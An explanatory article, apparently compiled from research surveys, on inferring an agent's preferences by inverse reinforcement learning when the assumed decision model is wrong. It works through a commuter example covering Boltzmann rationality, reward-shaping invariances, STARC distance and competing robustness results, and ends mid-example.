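# Inferring an agent's preferences with the wrong decision model: what happens when an agent is treated as a Markov decision process and is not one

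## Inferring preferences by assuming a Markov decision process

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. The result is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen to the agent, with larger numbers for what the agent prefers. Economists and psychologists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference. Skalse and Abate explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) that IRL extends this approach from single choices to long sequences of choices, in which one decision affects the next.

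Researchers have applied the method to driving, robotics, clinical decisions and animal behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest published application is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

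To infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how the agent decides. A driver who takes the slow road may like the scenery or may not know about the fast road, and the trip looks the same either way. Observers usually assume that the agent faces a Markov decision process and maximises its reward more or less reliably.

### The Markov decision process

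A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of choice over time with six parts. A commuter's morning is enough to show them all.

The states are the situations she can be in: at home, on the bus, on the bicycle, at work and dry, or at work and soaked. The actions are what she can do in each state. At home she can take the bus or ride the bicycle, and after that she can only carry on. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. She always arrives dry if she takes the bus, but if she cycles there is a 20 per cent chance that she arrives soaked. The starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state, and she always begins at home.

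The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each state s, action a and next state s′. Suppose boarding the bus has a reward of −1, because of the fare, and setting off by bicycle has a reward of 0. Arriving by bus is worth 10 to her. Arriving by bicycle is worth 12 if she is dry, because she enjoys the ride, and 2 if she is soaked. The sixth part, the discount factor γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step she waits for it, and here it is 0.9. The example ends when she reaches work, so she receives no reward after that.

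"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Yesterday's rain makes no difference to them unless the current state includes it.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the discounted total of rewards the agent can expect from that state onwards. The Q-function splits this up by action. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards:

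Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where E stands for the average over possible next states. For the commuter, the bus gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The bicycle brings an average arrival reward of 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, and so gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value, so an optimal commuter would cycle every day. Q* denotes the Q-function of an optimal policy.

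### Three standard assumptions about how the agent decides

IRL reverses this calculation by inferring the reward function from the observed policy. This requires a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The rule includes the assumed discount factor and transition function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count three behavioural models as standard because most IRL algorithms use one of them.

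The oldest assumption about the agent's behavior is that it is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, introduced the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces IRL by assuming an expert whose policy is optimal. But people make mistakes, and a commuter who prefers to cycle but takes the bus even once has done something an optimal agent with that preference would never do.

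Boltzmann rationality makes room for slips. Under this model the probability of an action rises with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Every action has some chance, and better actions have a larger one. The constant β sets how reliable the agent is. Near zero she chooses almost at random, and as β grows she approaches optimality. The formula is also known as the softmax.

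The third model, maximal causal entropy, changes the agent's objective. She maximises the expected discounted sum of R + αH, where H is the entropy of her policy in the current state (a measure of how evenly she spreads her probability over the actions) and α is a weight. In effect she receives a bonus for randomising. Her policy is again a softmax, but of a "soft" Q-function that includes future bonuses. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the bonus as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that every set of demonstrations is possible under the model. Skalse and Abate instead motivate it as roughly capturing a preference for plans that still work if the agent makes a mistake. For example, a traveller who knows she makes mistakes may well choose a direct train over a route with several changes that is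 slightly faster if she catches every connection.

Nobody considers these models a full account of human choice. Skalse and Abate cite work by Manu Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human data and data generated using the standard assumptions.

### The same behaviour under different models

Suppose the observer watches the commuter for a year, and she cycles on 73 per cent of mornings and takes the bus on the other 27 per cent. How much more does she like cycling than taking the bus?

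Under Boltzmann rationality the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two Q-values:

ln(0.73 / 0.27) = β × [Q*(home, cycle) − Q*(home, bus)].

The left side is very nearly 1. If β is 1, cycling is better by 1, which matches the rewards above. If β is 0.5, cycling is better by 2. An observer who assumes the agent is optimal infers a difference of 0, because an optimal agent mixes only between equally good actions.

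Maximum causal entropy with α = 1 also gives an answer of 1 in this small example, where the commuter has only one real decision to make. It gives a different answer when one decision follows another. If the bus stops at two places equally near the office, and a passenger can get off at either, the extra choice adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the soft value of being on the bus, or 0.62 after discounting. The 73/27 split then implies that cycling is better by about 1.6 in ordinary reward, since the bus has to be 0.62 worse to offset the bonus.

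So we could infer a difference of 0, 1, 1.6 or 2 from a year of identical mornings, depending on an assumption that we can't check using those mornings.

Some of these disagreements are more serious than others. If an agent follows the softmax, a wrong β "simply amounts to a rescaled reward", according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An observer who assumes β = 1 when the truth is 0.5 halves every number in the reward function but keeps their order. This doesn't affect conclusions about what the commuter would like best, though it would matter to anyone weighing her wishes against another person's. The optimality model's answer of 0 is a worse error because it implies that she is indifferent when she has a preference.

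### Misspecification and partial identifiability

Suppose the observer assumes the behavioural model f, while the agent follows the rule g. If the agent's true reward function is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and infers a reward function R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call f misspecified if it differs from g. The equation can hold exactly even when f is misspecified, so a perfect fit to the behaviour does not show that the observer has the right model.

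Partial identifiability is a separate difficulty that remains even when f and g are the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as the case in which several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. As an extreme example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits the behaviour of any optimal agent. Ng and Russell had already treated this as the key issue, which they called degeneracy, and proposed heuristics that favour reward functions that most clearly distinguish the observed policy from other policies.

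With partial identifiability alone, the true reward function is among the candidates, but the observer has trouble telling it from the others. Misspecification can exclude it from the candidates. If a commuter's β is 0.5 and the true difference is 2, an observer who wrongly sets β to 1 will infer a set of reward functions that all make the difference 1.

### Changes to the reward that leave the ranking of policies alone

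Several reward functions may fit the data, but if they all rank all policies in the same order, an observer who wants to know which policy the agent would prefer can use any of them. Three kinds of change to a reward function preserve this order, and the commuter's rewards illustrate each.

| | Original | S'-redistribution | Potential shaping | Scaling by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding the bus | −1 | −1 | 8 | −2 |
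| Setting off by bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arriving by bus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Arriving by bicycle, dry (80%) | 12 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| Arriving by bicycle, soaked (20%) | 2 | 22 | 2 | 4 |
| Q-value of the bus | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Q-value of the bicycle | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

S'-redistribution (S' stands for the random next state) moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. In the table, it turns a commuter who hates being soaked into one who enjoys it. The average reward for arriving is 10 in both cases, so she makes the same choices. S'-redistribution can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens, such as arriving soaked after taking the bus.

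Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace R(s, a, s′) by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to γΦ, so the two cancel. In the table, Φ is 10 on the bus and 0 elsewhere. This moves all the reward for taking the bus from arriving to boarding, without changing the bus's value of 8.

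Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It stretches the differences between policies and keeps their order.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. They also prove that a Boltzmann-rational or maximal-causal-entropy policy determines the agent's reward function up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution only. (Scaling is not included because a known β or α fixes the scale.) An observer with the right model of either kind and enough data can therefore recover the true ranking of policies. An observer who uses the optimality model learns less. If a commuter cycles every day, the observer can infer that the bus is worse for her, but not whether it is slightly worse or unbearable.

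Potential shaping is harmless only at a particular discount factor, and S'-redistribution only under a particular transition function. If the chance of rain rises to 50 per cent, the bicycle's value under the original rewards falls to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the commuter should take the bus. Under the redistributed rewards it rises to 0.9 × 14.5, about 13, and she should cycle, because those rewards are higher when she gets wet. If instead the chance of rain stays the same and the discount factor falls to 0.5, the original rewards still favour the bicycle, by 5 to 4, but the shaped rewards favour the bus, by 8 to 5. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose makers inferred its reward function from city traffic without separating preferences from the way that traffic moves. The car may do well in the city and fail in the countryside.

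### Copying behaviour and learning what someone wants

People use IRL either to imitate an agent or to infer its preferences, and a wrong behavioural model does much less damage to imitation. In imitation learning, the inferred reward function is only an intermediate step towards reproducing what the agent does. Skalse and Abate note that it need not reflect the agent's real intentions as long as it helps the imitation. Errors can even cancel, because an observer who inverts the wrong model f to get a reward function, and then applies f to that reward function, gets the observed policy back exactly.

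Rawat and Rust describe an estimator that sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it. For the commuter, the rewards are −0.31 for cycling, −1.31 for the bus and 0 for everything that happens afterwards. With β = 1, these rewards reproduce the 73/27 split perfectly, but they have no terms for rain, fares or the pleasure of the ride. At a 50 per cent chance of rain, they still predict cycling on 73 per cent of mornings, whereas the commuter described above, with β = 1, would cycle on about 15 per cent.

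In preference elicitation, the observer wants the reward function itself. An assistant that plans the commuter's journeys has to know what she would choose in weather it has never observed her in. It should also avoid her mistakes, which a faithful copy of her behaviour would repeat. Errors in the inferred reward function don't cancel here, because the assistant maximises that function instead of running it back through f, so anything the observer wrongly counted as a preference becomes one of the assistant's goals.

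### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists working on dynamic discrete choice developed much the same mathematics more than a decade before IRL was named. Their field estimates preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to replace an engine or whether to trade in a car. John Rust, who helped found the field in the 1980s, co-wrote the 2026 survey.

In an MDP, an optimal agent generally has one best action in each state. But two people in the same observed state often act differently, and so does the same person on different mornings. Taken literally, the model gives such data a probability of zero. To explain this variation, economists assumed that the observer does not see the whole state. The agent and the observer both see one part, s, but only the agent sees the rest, ε, which adds an amount ε(a) to the reward of each action a. For example, the commuter's knee may hurt today, or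 a friend may be taking the bus. She always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), which is optimal given everything she sees.

To get action probabilities, the analyst assumes a distribution for ε. If the values of ε are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale σ, the probability of each action is exp(Q/σ) divided by the sum of exp(Q/σ) over all actions. This is the softmax again, which economists call the logit formula. Its Q satisfies the same equation as the soft Q-function of maximal causal entropy with α = σ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise treats the two frameworks as one structural model.

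The interpretations therefore give the same numbers but explain them differently. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of her own policy, while Gleave and Toyer treat the entropy term as a way to accommodate mistakes. Even when every estimated reward is the same, the choice of interpretation matters for the commuter's welfare. Suppose someone takes away her bus pass. If her bus rides were mistakes, she gains, because her mixture of 73 per cent cycling and 27 per cent bus was worth 8.73 on average, and cycling every day is worth 9. If she took the bus for good private reasons, she loses, because the freedom to respond to them was worth ln(e⁹ + e⁸), or about 9.31.

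Economists infer preferences to answer such welfare questions. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data reveal little about the effects of a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham, Rust and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed what would happen under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a prediction requires preferences that stay the same when the environment changes, which a summary of past behaviour does not provide.

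The method also needs assumptions. Rawat and Rust count 321 unknown numbers in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor of a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, but the agent's policy supplies only 20 numbers to infer them from. To close this gap, analysts often take the discount factor as known and commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about what her actions will do match the real probabilities. They may also fix in advance the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if those fixed rewards are wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still return the wrong rewards.

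Both fields have examined the assumption of rationality least. Rawat and Rust observe that a program such as AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so humans are evidently not perfect optimisers. They add that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of imperfect optimisers.

### What an observer can get wrong

Any of the following could produce the commuter's 73/27 split, and an observer who uses a standard model will interpret each as a fact about her rewards.

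- Rationality: she may take the bus out of habit, which pulls in one direction and does not average out as random error does.
- Time preference: she may care far less about the rest of the day than the assumed discount factor implies, or discount in a way that no single factor describes.
- Beliefs: she may think it rains on half of all mornings.
- Information: she may leave home without being able to see the sky, or with a forecast that the observer has not read.
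- Options: on some mornings the bicycle may have a flat tyre, so that the bus was never a choice.
- The form of her preferences: she may want to cycle at least three times a week, and no reward for single steps between these five states can express that.

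## When a wrong model still gives roughly the right preferences

A wrong model can still give roughly the right preferences. The observer who set the commuter's β to 1 when it was really 0.5 still ranked all her options in the right order. Nobody will ever have an exact model of how a person decides, so IRL can reveal preferences only if small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward function.

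Researchers have come to nearly opposite conclusions about whether a small error in the decision model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that very small errors in the standard models, and in many others, can produce very large errors in the reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a small error in the model guarantees a small error in the reward, and they report experiments in which better models steadily gave better rewards. The theorems are compatible because the two groups measure error differently and make different assumptions about what the observer knows beforehand.

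### What it means for a model to be robust

As before, f is the model the observer assumes, g is the rule the agent follows, R\* is her true reward function and R_h is the one the observer infers. Skalse and Abate fix a tolerance ε and a distance between reward functions. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- Whatever R\* is, every R_h that fits the agent's behaviour lies within ε of it. In symbols, if f(R_h) = g(R\*), then R_h and R\* are at most ε apart.
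- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce too. Otherwise the observer may see behaviour that the model rules out, and what happens then depends on the details of the algorithm.
- The observer would also come within ε of the truth if f were right. In symbols, if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- f and g differ, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

Skalse and Abate ask how well a wrong model would do if it were right, so that they can exclude models that succeed only by luck. Suppose the observer's model f predicts the same policy for two very different reward functions, but agents who follow g never adopt that policy. The observer would then always infer a reward function close to the true one, but only because the agents happen to avoid the one case in which f is ambiguous.

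This requirement rules out the optimality model almost entirely, because optimal behaviour leaves much of the agent's ranking unknown. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless there is only one state and two actions, this gap means the model is not robust to any misspecification once ε is small enough.

The definition is also strict because it covers every possible R\*. The model fails if the observer's inference is badly wrong for even one reward function, however unlikely anyone is to have it.

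### How far apart two reward functions are

The obvious way to measure the error in an inferred reward function is by its Euclidean distance from the true one. The observer treats each function as a list of numbers, squares the differences between the two lists, adds them up and takes the square root.

The Euclidean distance between two reward functions can be a misleading measure of how much the preferences they represent differ. Suppose the commuter faces the same decision every morning, in a single state, and can now walk as well. Her rewards are 8 for the bus, 9 for cycling and 4 for walking. Doubling them gives a reward function 12.7 away from the original, although she still wants the same things. Rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and −0.03 are only 0.07 away from their negatives, although the two reward functions rank her options in opposite orders.

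Skalse and Abate use a different measure, the STARC distance (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which ignores every change that leaves the ranking of policies alone. It takes three steps to compute:

1. Take all the reward functions that potential shaping and S'-redistribution can make out of the original, and keep the one with the smallest Euclidean length. In the one-state example, S'-redistribution can change nothing and potential shaping can only add the same amount to every reward. The step therefore amounts to subtracting the average, which is 7, and it leaves 1, 2 and −3.
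2. Divide by the length of the result, so that scaling makes no difference. Here the length is √14, or about 3.74, which gives 0.27, 0.53 and −0.80. (A reward function that is zero after the first step stays at zero.)
3. Do the same to the other reward function, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

| Rewards for bus, bicycle and walking | Euclidean distance from 8, 9, 4 | STARC distance from 8, 9, 4 |
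|---|---|---|
| 16, 18, 8 (everything doubled) | 12.7 | 0 |
| 9, 8, 4 (bus and bicycle exchanged) | 1.4 | 0.19 |
| 7, 7, 7 (indifferent) | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 12, 3, 6 (at right angles) | 7.5 | 0.71 |
| 6, 5, 10 (order reversed) | 7.5 | 1 |

The last two rows are equally far from the original by Euclidean distance, but only one reverses her preferences. Skalse and Abate describe a STARC distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. By their formula, though, orthogonal reward functions are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

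The main argument for the STARC distance is its connection to regret, which is what the agent loses when someone acts on the wrong reward function. Suppose an assistant switches the commuter from one policy to another because R_h rates the new one at least as highly. Her loss under R\*, as a fraction of the gap between her best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some pair of policies, it is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. In the row where bus and bicycle change places, the assistant would put her on the bus, and she would lose 1 out of a possible 5. Skalse and Abate prove that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

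### Errors that do no harm

With a distance in hand, Skalse and Abate can describe every error that a given model tolerates. Their theorem covers any model that reveals the agent's ranking of policies when it is right, as Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy do. Such a model f is ε-robust to misspecification with a different rule g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R,

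where t is some change to the reward function that never moves it by more than ε. In other words, the agent has to behave just as the model would predict for someone with slightly different preferences.

Suppose g has this form. The observer sees f(t(R\*)) and infers some R_h that gives the same policy under f. Since that policy determines the ranking, R_h is at distance 0 from t(R\*), and therefore at most ε from R\*. Conversely, suppose f is ε-robust to g, and let t(R\*) be the reward function the observer infers from an agent with reward function R\*. By the definition of robustness, t(R\*) is within ε of R\*. It also reproduces the agent's behaviour under f, so g has the required form.

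The theorem replaces a question about behaviour with an easier one about rewards. The change t may include any amount of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. Skalse and Abate calculate that it may also include one further change, of length at most about 2ε times the length of the reward function after the first STARC step. The commuter's reward function has length 3.74 after that step, so a tolerance of ε = 0.1 allows a further change of length about 0.74.

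Suppose she has a habit of taking the bus, and it affects her choices exactly as an extra reward of 0.5 for the bus would. An observer who doesn't know about the habit infers rewards of 8.5, 9 and 4, which are at a STARC distance of only 0.05 from her true rewards. But the theorem requires the change to be small for every reward function she might have had. If she slightly disliked the bus, with a reward of −0.1, and did not care whether she cycled or walked, the same habit would make her look like someone who likes the bus, and the STARC distance would be 1. The Boltzmann model is therefore not robust to a habit of fixed strength at any tolerance below 1, even though the habit has little effect on the inferred preferences when her true preferences are strong.

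A wrong β is harmless without any such reservation, because it only rescales the inferred reward, and scaling has a STARC distance of 0. Skalse and Abate also prove that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that still lets the observer rank policies exactly right. The agent's β may depend on her reward function in any way, so she may be more careful when more is at stake, but it must be the same in every state. This excludes a commuter who is half asleep at home and alert by the time she reaches the office. Likewise, a wrong weight α is the only such error in the maximal causal entropy model.

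A model can be wrong about how the scale of a reward function affects behaviour and still lead to the right preferences, because the ranking of policies does not depend on scale. Any useful continuous model, meaning one in which a tiny change in the reward function makes only a tiny change in the policy, has to respond to scale somewhere. If it did not, shrinking a reward function towards zero would never change the policy, but continuity requires the policy to approach the one for a reward of zero everywhere. The two policies would therefore be the same, and the model would predict the same behaviour for every reward function.

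The observer's model can be wrong in many more ways if the inferred preferences only need to give the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model then works for any agent who takes every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest probability. Such an agent may choose her second-best action far more often than the model predicts, or choose among the bad ones by habit.

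An agent who follows maximal causal entropy can break this rule. In the earlier example of the bus with two stops, an α of 2 raises the value of the bus from 8 to about 9.25, above the bicycle's 9, so the commuter takes the bus on 53 per cent of mornings. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that she prefers the bus, although her rewards favour the bicycle.

### Small changes in behaviour

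Few real agents behave exactly like a Boltzmann-rational agent with slightly different rewards, so a guarantee that did not depend on the form of the error would help. If the model always predicts a policy close to the agent's real policy, is the inferred reward function also close to the real one?

Skalse and Abate show when an observer with a slightly wrong model can still infer roughly the right reward function. Suppose the agent's real policy is never more than δ from the one the model predicts. The observer's error stays within ε for every such agent if and only if the model predicts policies more than δ apart for any two reward functions more than ε apart. If the model predicts almost the same policy for two very different reward functions, a slight change in behaviour can make an agent with one look like an agent with the other.

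They then prove that no continuous behavioural model meets this requirement, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. The result holds for Euclidean distance between policies and for similar distances. Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy are both continuous, so neither meets the requirement.

The proof uses a tiny reward function and its negative. For example, a commuter with a β of 1 chooses each morning between cycling and the bus. She cycles on 50.25 per cent of mornings if cycling is better for her by 0.01, and on 49.75 per cent if the bus is better by the same amount. The policies are almost identical, but the STARC distance between the reward functions is 1, the largest possible. Even an observer with the right model could confuse them, because over 365 mornings chance alone typically moves the observed share of cycling by 2.6 percentage points.

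Skalse and Abate concede that the example alone is not too concerning, since few agents are so close to indifferent. They also prove that considering only reward functions above some minimum length does not solve the problem if the observer measures the length before removing potential shaping. In the one-state example, rewards of 100.01, 100.02 and 99.97 form a long vector, even though the commuter hardly cares how she travels.

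A minimum length works better if it applies after the first STARC step, where the length reflects how much she cares, but the observer also needs a maximum. Suppose the bus is worse than the bicycle by 20 and walking is worse than the bicycle by 40. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with a β of 1 then cycles on all but about two mornings in a billion. A commuter with the penalties for the bus and walking swapped does the same. No realistic amount of data could separate the two commuters, but their reward functions are at a STARC distance of 0.5. With both limits on the length, a small enough change in a Boltzmann-rational policy guarantees a small error in the reward function, though how small the change must be depends on the limits.

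### A bound on the error

Hong and colleagues start from a narrower problem, in which the observer already knows the form of the reward function and has to find only some parameters, θ. The observer chooses the values that make the agent's actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the error in the reward as the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones, θ\*. They measure the error in the model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, they take the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to its predicted probability, and average this over the agent's actions. The divergence is zero when the predicted policy is the same as the real one.

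They too begin with a negative result, which holds for any MDP with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small. In each case, some agent stays within that limit in every state and for every θ, but its inferred parameters have a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This agent gives each observed action the highest probability density, so in that sense the result does not depend on an unlikely action.

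In their example, an agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ). She favours numbers near 0 when θ is near 0, and numbers near 1 when θ is near 1. The observer sees her pick 1, assumes Boltzmann rationality and infers that θ is about 1. In fact θ is almost 0, but she overrates a tiny band of numbers around 1, which makes her a billion times more likely to pick each of them than Boltzmann rationality implies. If the band is one trillionth wide, she picks from it only about three times in 10,000, so her overall policy hardly differs from the Boltzmann model. The observer infers the wrong θ because the only choice he saw came from that band.

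Hong and colleagues consider such an agent too contrived to worry about, since her bias falls on exactly the actions in the data. Their main theorem excludes her by means of two assumptions. One is that a unique θ fits the data best under the agent's true policy. The other is strong log-concavity, which concerns the logarithm of an action's probability as a function of θ. In both the real policy and the model, this function must curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c, for some positive c. They then prove that

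expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the states the agent visits, at her true θ\*.

With plenty of data, the bound follows from the model's loss, which is the average negative log-probability it gives to the agent's actions. At θ\*, the loss exceeds the lowest that any model could achieve by exactly the divergence. The inferred θ has the lowest loss that this model can achieve, so the loss at θ\* exceeds the loss at the inferred θ by at most the divergence. Strong log-concavity means that this difference is at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ\* and the inferred θ. The squared distance therefore cannot exceed 2/c times the divergence, so an observer who wants to halve the bound on the distance has to cut the divergence to a quarter.

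The bound is more useful when c is larger. For a commuter with two options and a β of 1, let θ be the amount by which cycling is better. The curvature is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she cycles. If θ must lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2 and the divergence is multiplied by 10. If θ may lie between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the multiplier rises to about 300. If θ may take any value, no positive c exists. The bound is weakest for agents who rarely make mistakes, because their behaviour reveals little about how strongly they prefer what they choose.

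Log-concavity can also fail in simple problems. Roughly, it requires that if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where the best outcome of going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is optimal when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between, so an observer who sees the agent go up cannot tell which of the two ranges θ is in.

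Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two specific mistakes, a false belief about the transition function and a wrong discount factor. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.97 mistaken for 0.98, the bound guarantees only that the divergence is below 500, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

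### Experiments with simulated and human mistakes

Such constants are a poor guide to typical errors, so the experiments matter more than the bounds. Hong and colleagues first used three small grids, each eight squares by four. An agent tried to reach a goal worth θ but could stop instead at a nearer waypoint worth 1. It had to avoid lava, which trapped it with a reward of 0, and on 30 per cent of moves it slipped in an unintended direction. The observer assumed that the agent was noisily optimal and chose among 64 values of θ between 1 and 4. The true value was 3.

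The simulated agents each had one of two biases, which was tested at increasing strengths. Some agents underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too boldly, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily. In all three grids, small divergences between the agent's policy and the model went with small errors in θ, and the errors grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

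Hong and colleagues then turned to Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad. Here θ was the horizontal position of the pad. One group of simulated pilots misjudged how much acceleration a unit of thrust would give. Another had not finished learning the game, which the researchers simulated by stopping training early. The error in θ again grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

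For the final experiment, 10 people played a version of the game with simpler controls. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. The researchers treated the imitation policy as the real agent. They started with an observer who assumed near-optimal flying, then mixed increasing amounts of the human policy into the observer's model until it matched the agent. The error in θ fell as the model improved, and a small error in the model never produced a very large error in θ. They found the same pattern when they kept the observer's model near-optimal and shifted the agent from optimal to human flying.

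These results are encouraging, but the design made them more likely. In the human experiment, the observer's model moved in a straight line towards the policy that generated the data, so the error was bound to end up small. A researcher improving a model of human behaviour has no such direct path, and may correct one of two biases that had been cancelling each other out while leaving the other in place. The "human" was also a composite of 10 players, which may be smoother and more regular than any one of them.

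The most important limitation is that every experiment inferred a single number. In the grids, the waypoint and the lava fixed the scale, so no value of θ between 1 and 4 could describe an agent who was almost indifferent to everything. Potential shaping also could not turn one candidate reward function into another. The ambiguities behind Skalse and Abate's counterexamples therefore could not arise.

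### Why the two groups disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring distance differently. Both theorems hold for a commuter who prefers cycling by 0.01 but has a slight habit, worth 0.02, of taking the bus. She cycles on 49.75 per cent of mornings, and an observer who ignores the habit infers that she prefers the bus by 0.01. The squared error is 0.0004, just inside the limit of about 0.0005 that Hong and colleagues' theorem gives when θ lies between −1 and 1, but the STARC distance is 1.

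Which distance is more useful depends on what the observer does next. If an assistant put her on the bus, she would lose 0.01 each morning. That loss is negligible if the units mean something, such as pounds, and she has larger concerns elsewhere. The STARC distance compares the loss with the most she could lose in this decision, which is also 0.01, so by this measure the loss is total. The distance can therefore be large even for trivial mistakes like this one, but it doesn't depend on the units or on how the observer wrote the reward function.

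That independence matters more when the observer infers a whole reward function, not just one parameter. Potential shaping then always gives other reward functions that fit equally well, so there is no unique best fit and Hong and colleagues' theorem does not apply. Skalse and Abate object that the uniqueness assumption fails in most real cases and that strong log-concavity is "rather opaque". Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They set identifiability aside as a separate problem and warn that anyone who relies on their bound where log-concavity fails risks "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

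The groups also differ over how much a rare failure should count. A model fails Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness if even one reward function causes a large error, whereas Hong and colleagues average over the data that a particular agent would produce. Skalse and Abate also describe a less strict analysis, in which the observer considers only a set of reward functions that has, for example, a 95 per cent probability of containing the true one. If the model is robust within that set, the observer comes within ε of the truth with at least that probability. Hong and colleagues' experiments resemble an extreme case, in which the set contains a few dozen reward functions and is certain to include the true one.

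How far a wrong model can be trusted therefore depends on prior knowledge. An engineer who knows that a pilot wants to land, and lacks only the position of the pad, has good reason to expect a better model to give a better answer. Someone who infers a person's wishes without knowing what they depend on cannot rely on Hong and colleagues' bound. Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out a general guarantee in that case, although they do not show how often large errors would occur.

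The objection that the worst case is too rare to matter is strongest against the perturbation theorem, whose proof relies on nearly indifferent agents. It is weaker against Skalse and Abate's theorems on a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function. Under those errors, every reward function, however ordinary, has a badly wrong alternative that the observer cannot distinguish from it by behaviour, and only prior knowledge can rule out that alternative.

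## Systematic mistakes read as preferences

Boltzmann rationality assumes that an agent's mistakes are random and independent of each other. Such mistakes average out over a few hundred decisions, and their frequency even shows how much the agent cares. But many human mistakes repeat. Someone who misjudges the same junction every morning and ends up on the wrong road makes the same recorded choices as someone who likes that road.

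### The same wrong turn ten times

Suppose the right-hand road to work is worth 1 unit more to a driver than the left-hand road, but she learned the left-hand road first and has turned left out of habit on each of the past ten mornings. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1 compares the hypothesis that she prefers the right-hand road by 1 unit with the hypothesis that she prefers the left-hand road by 1 unit.

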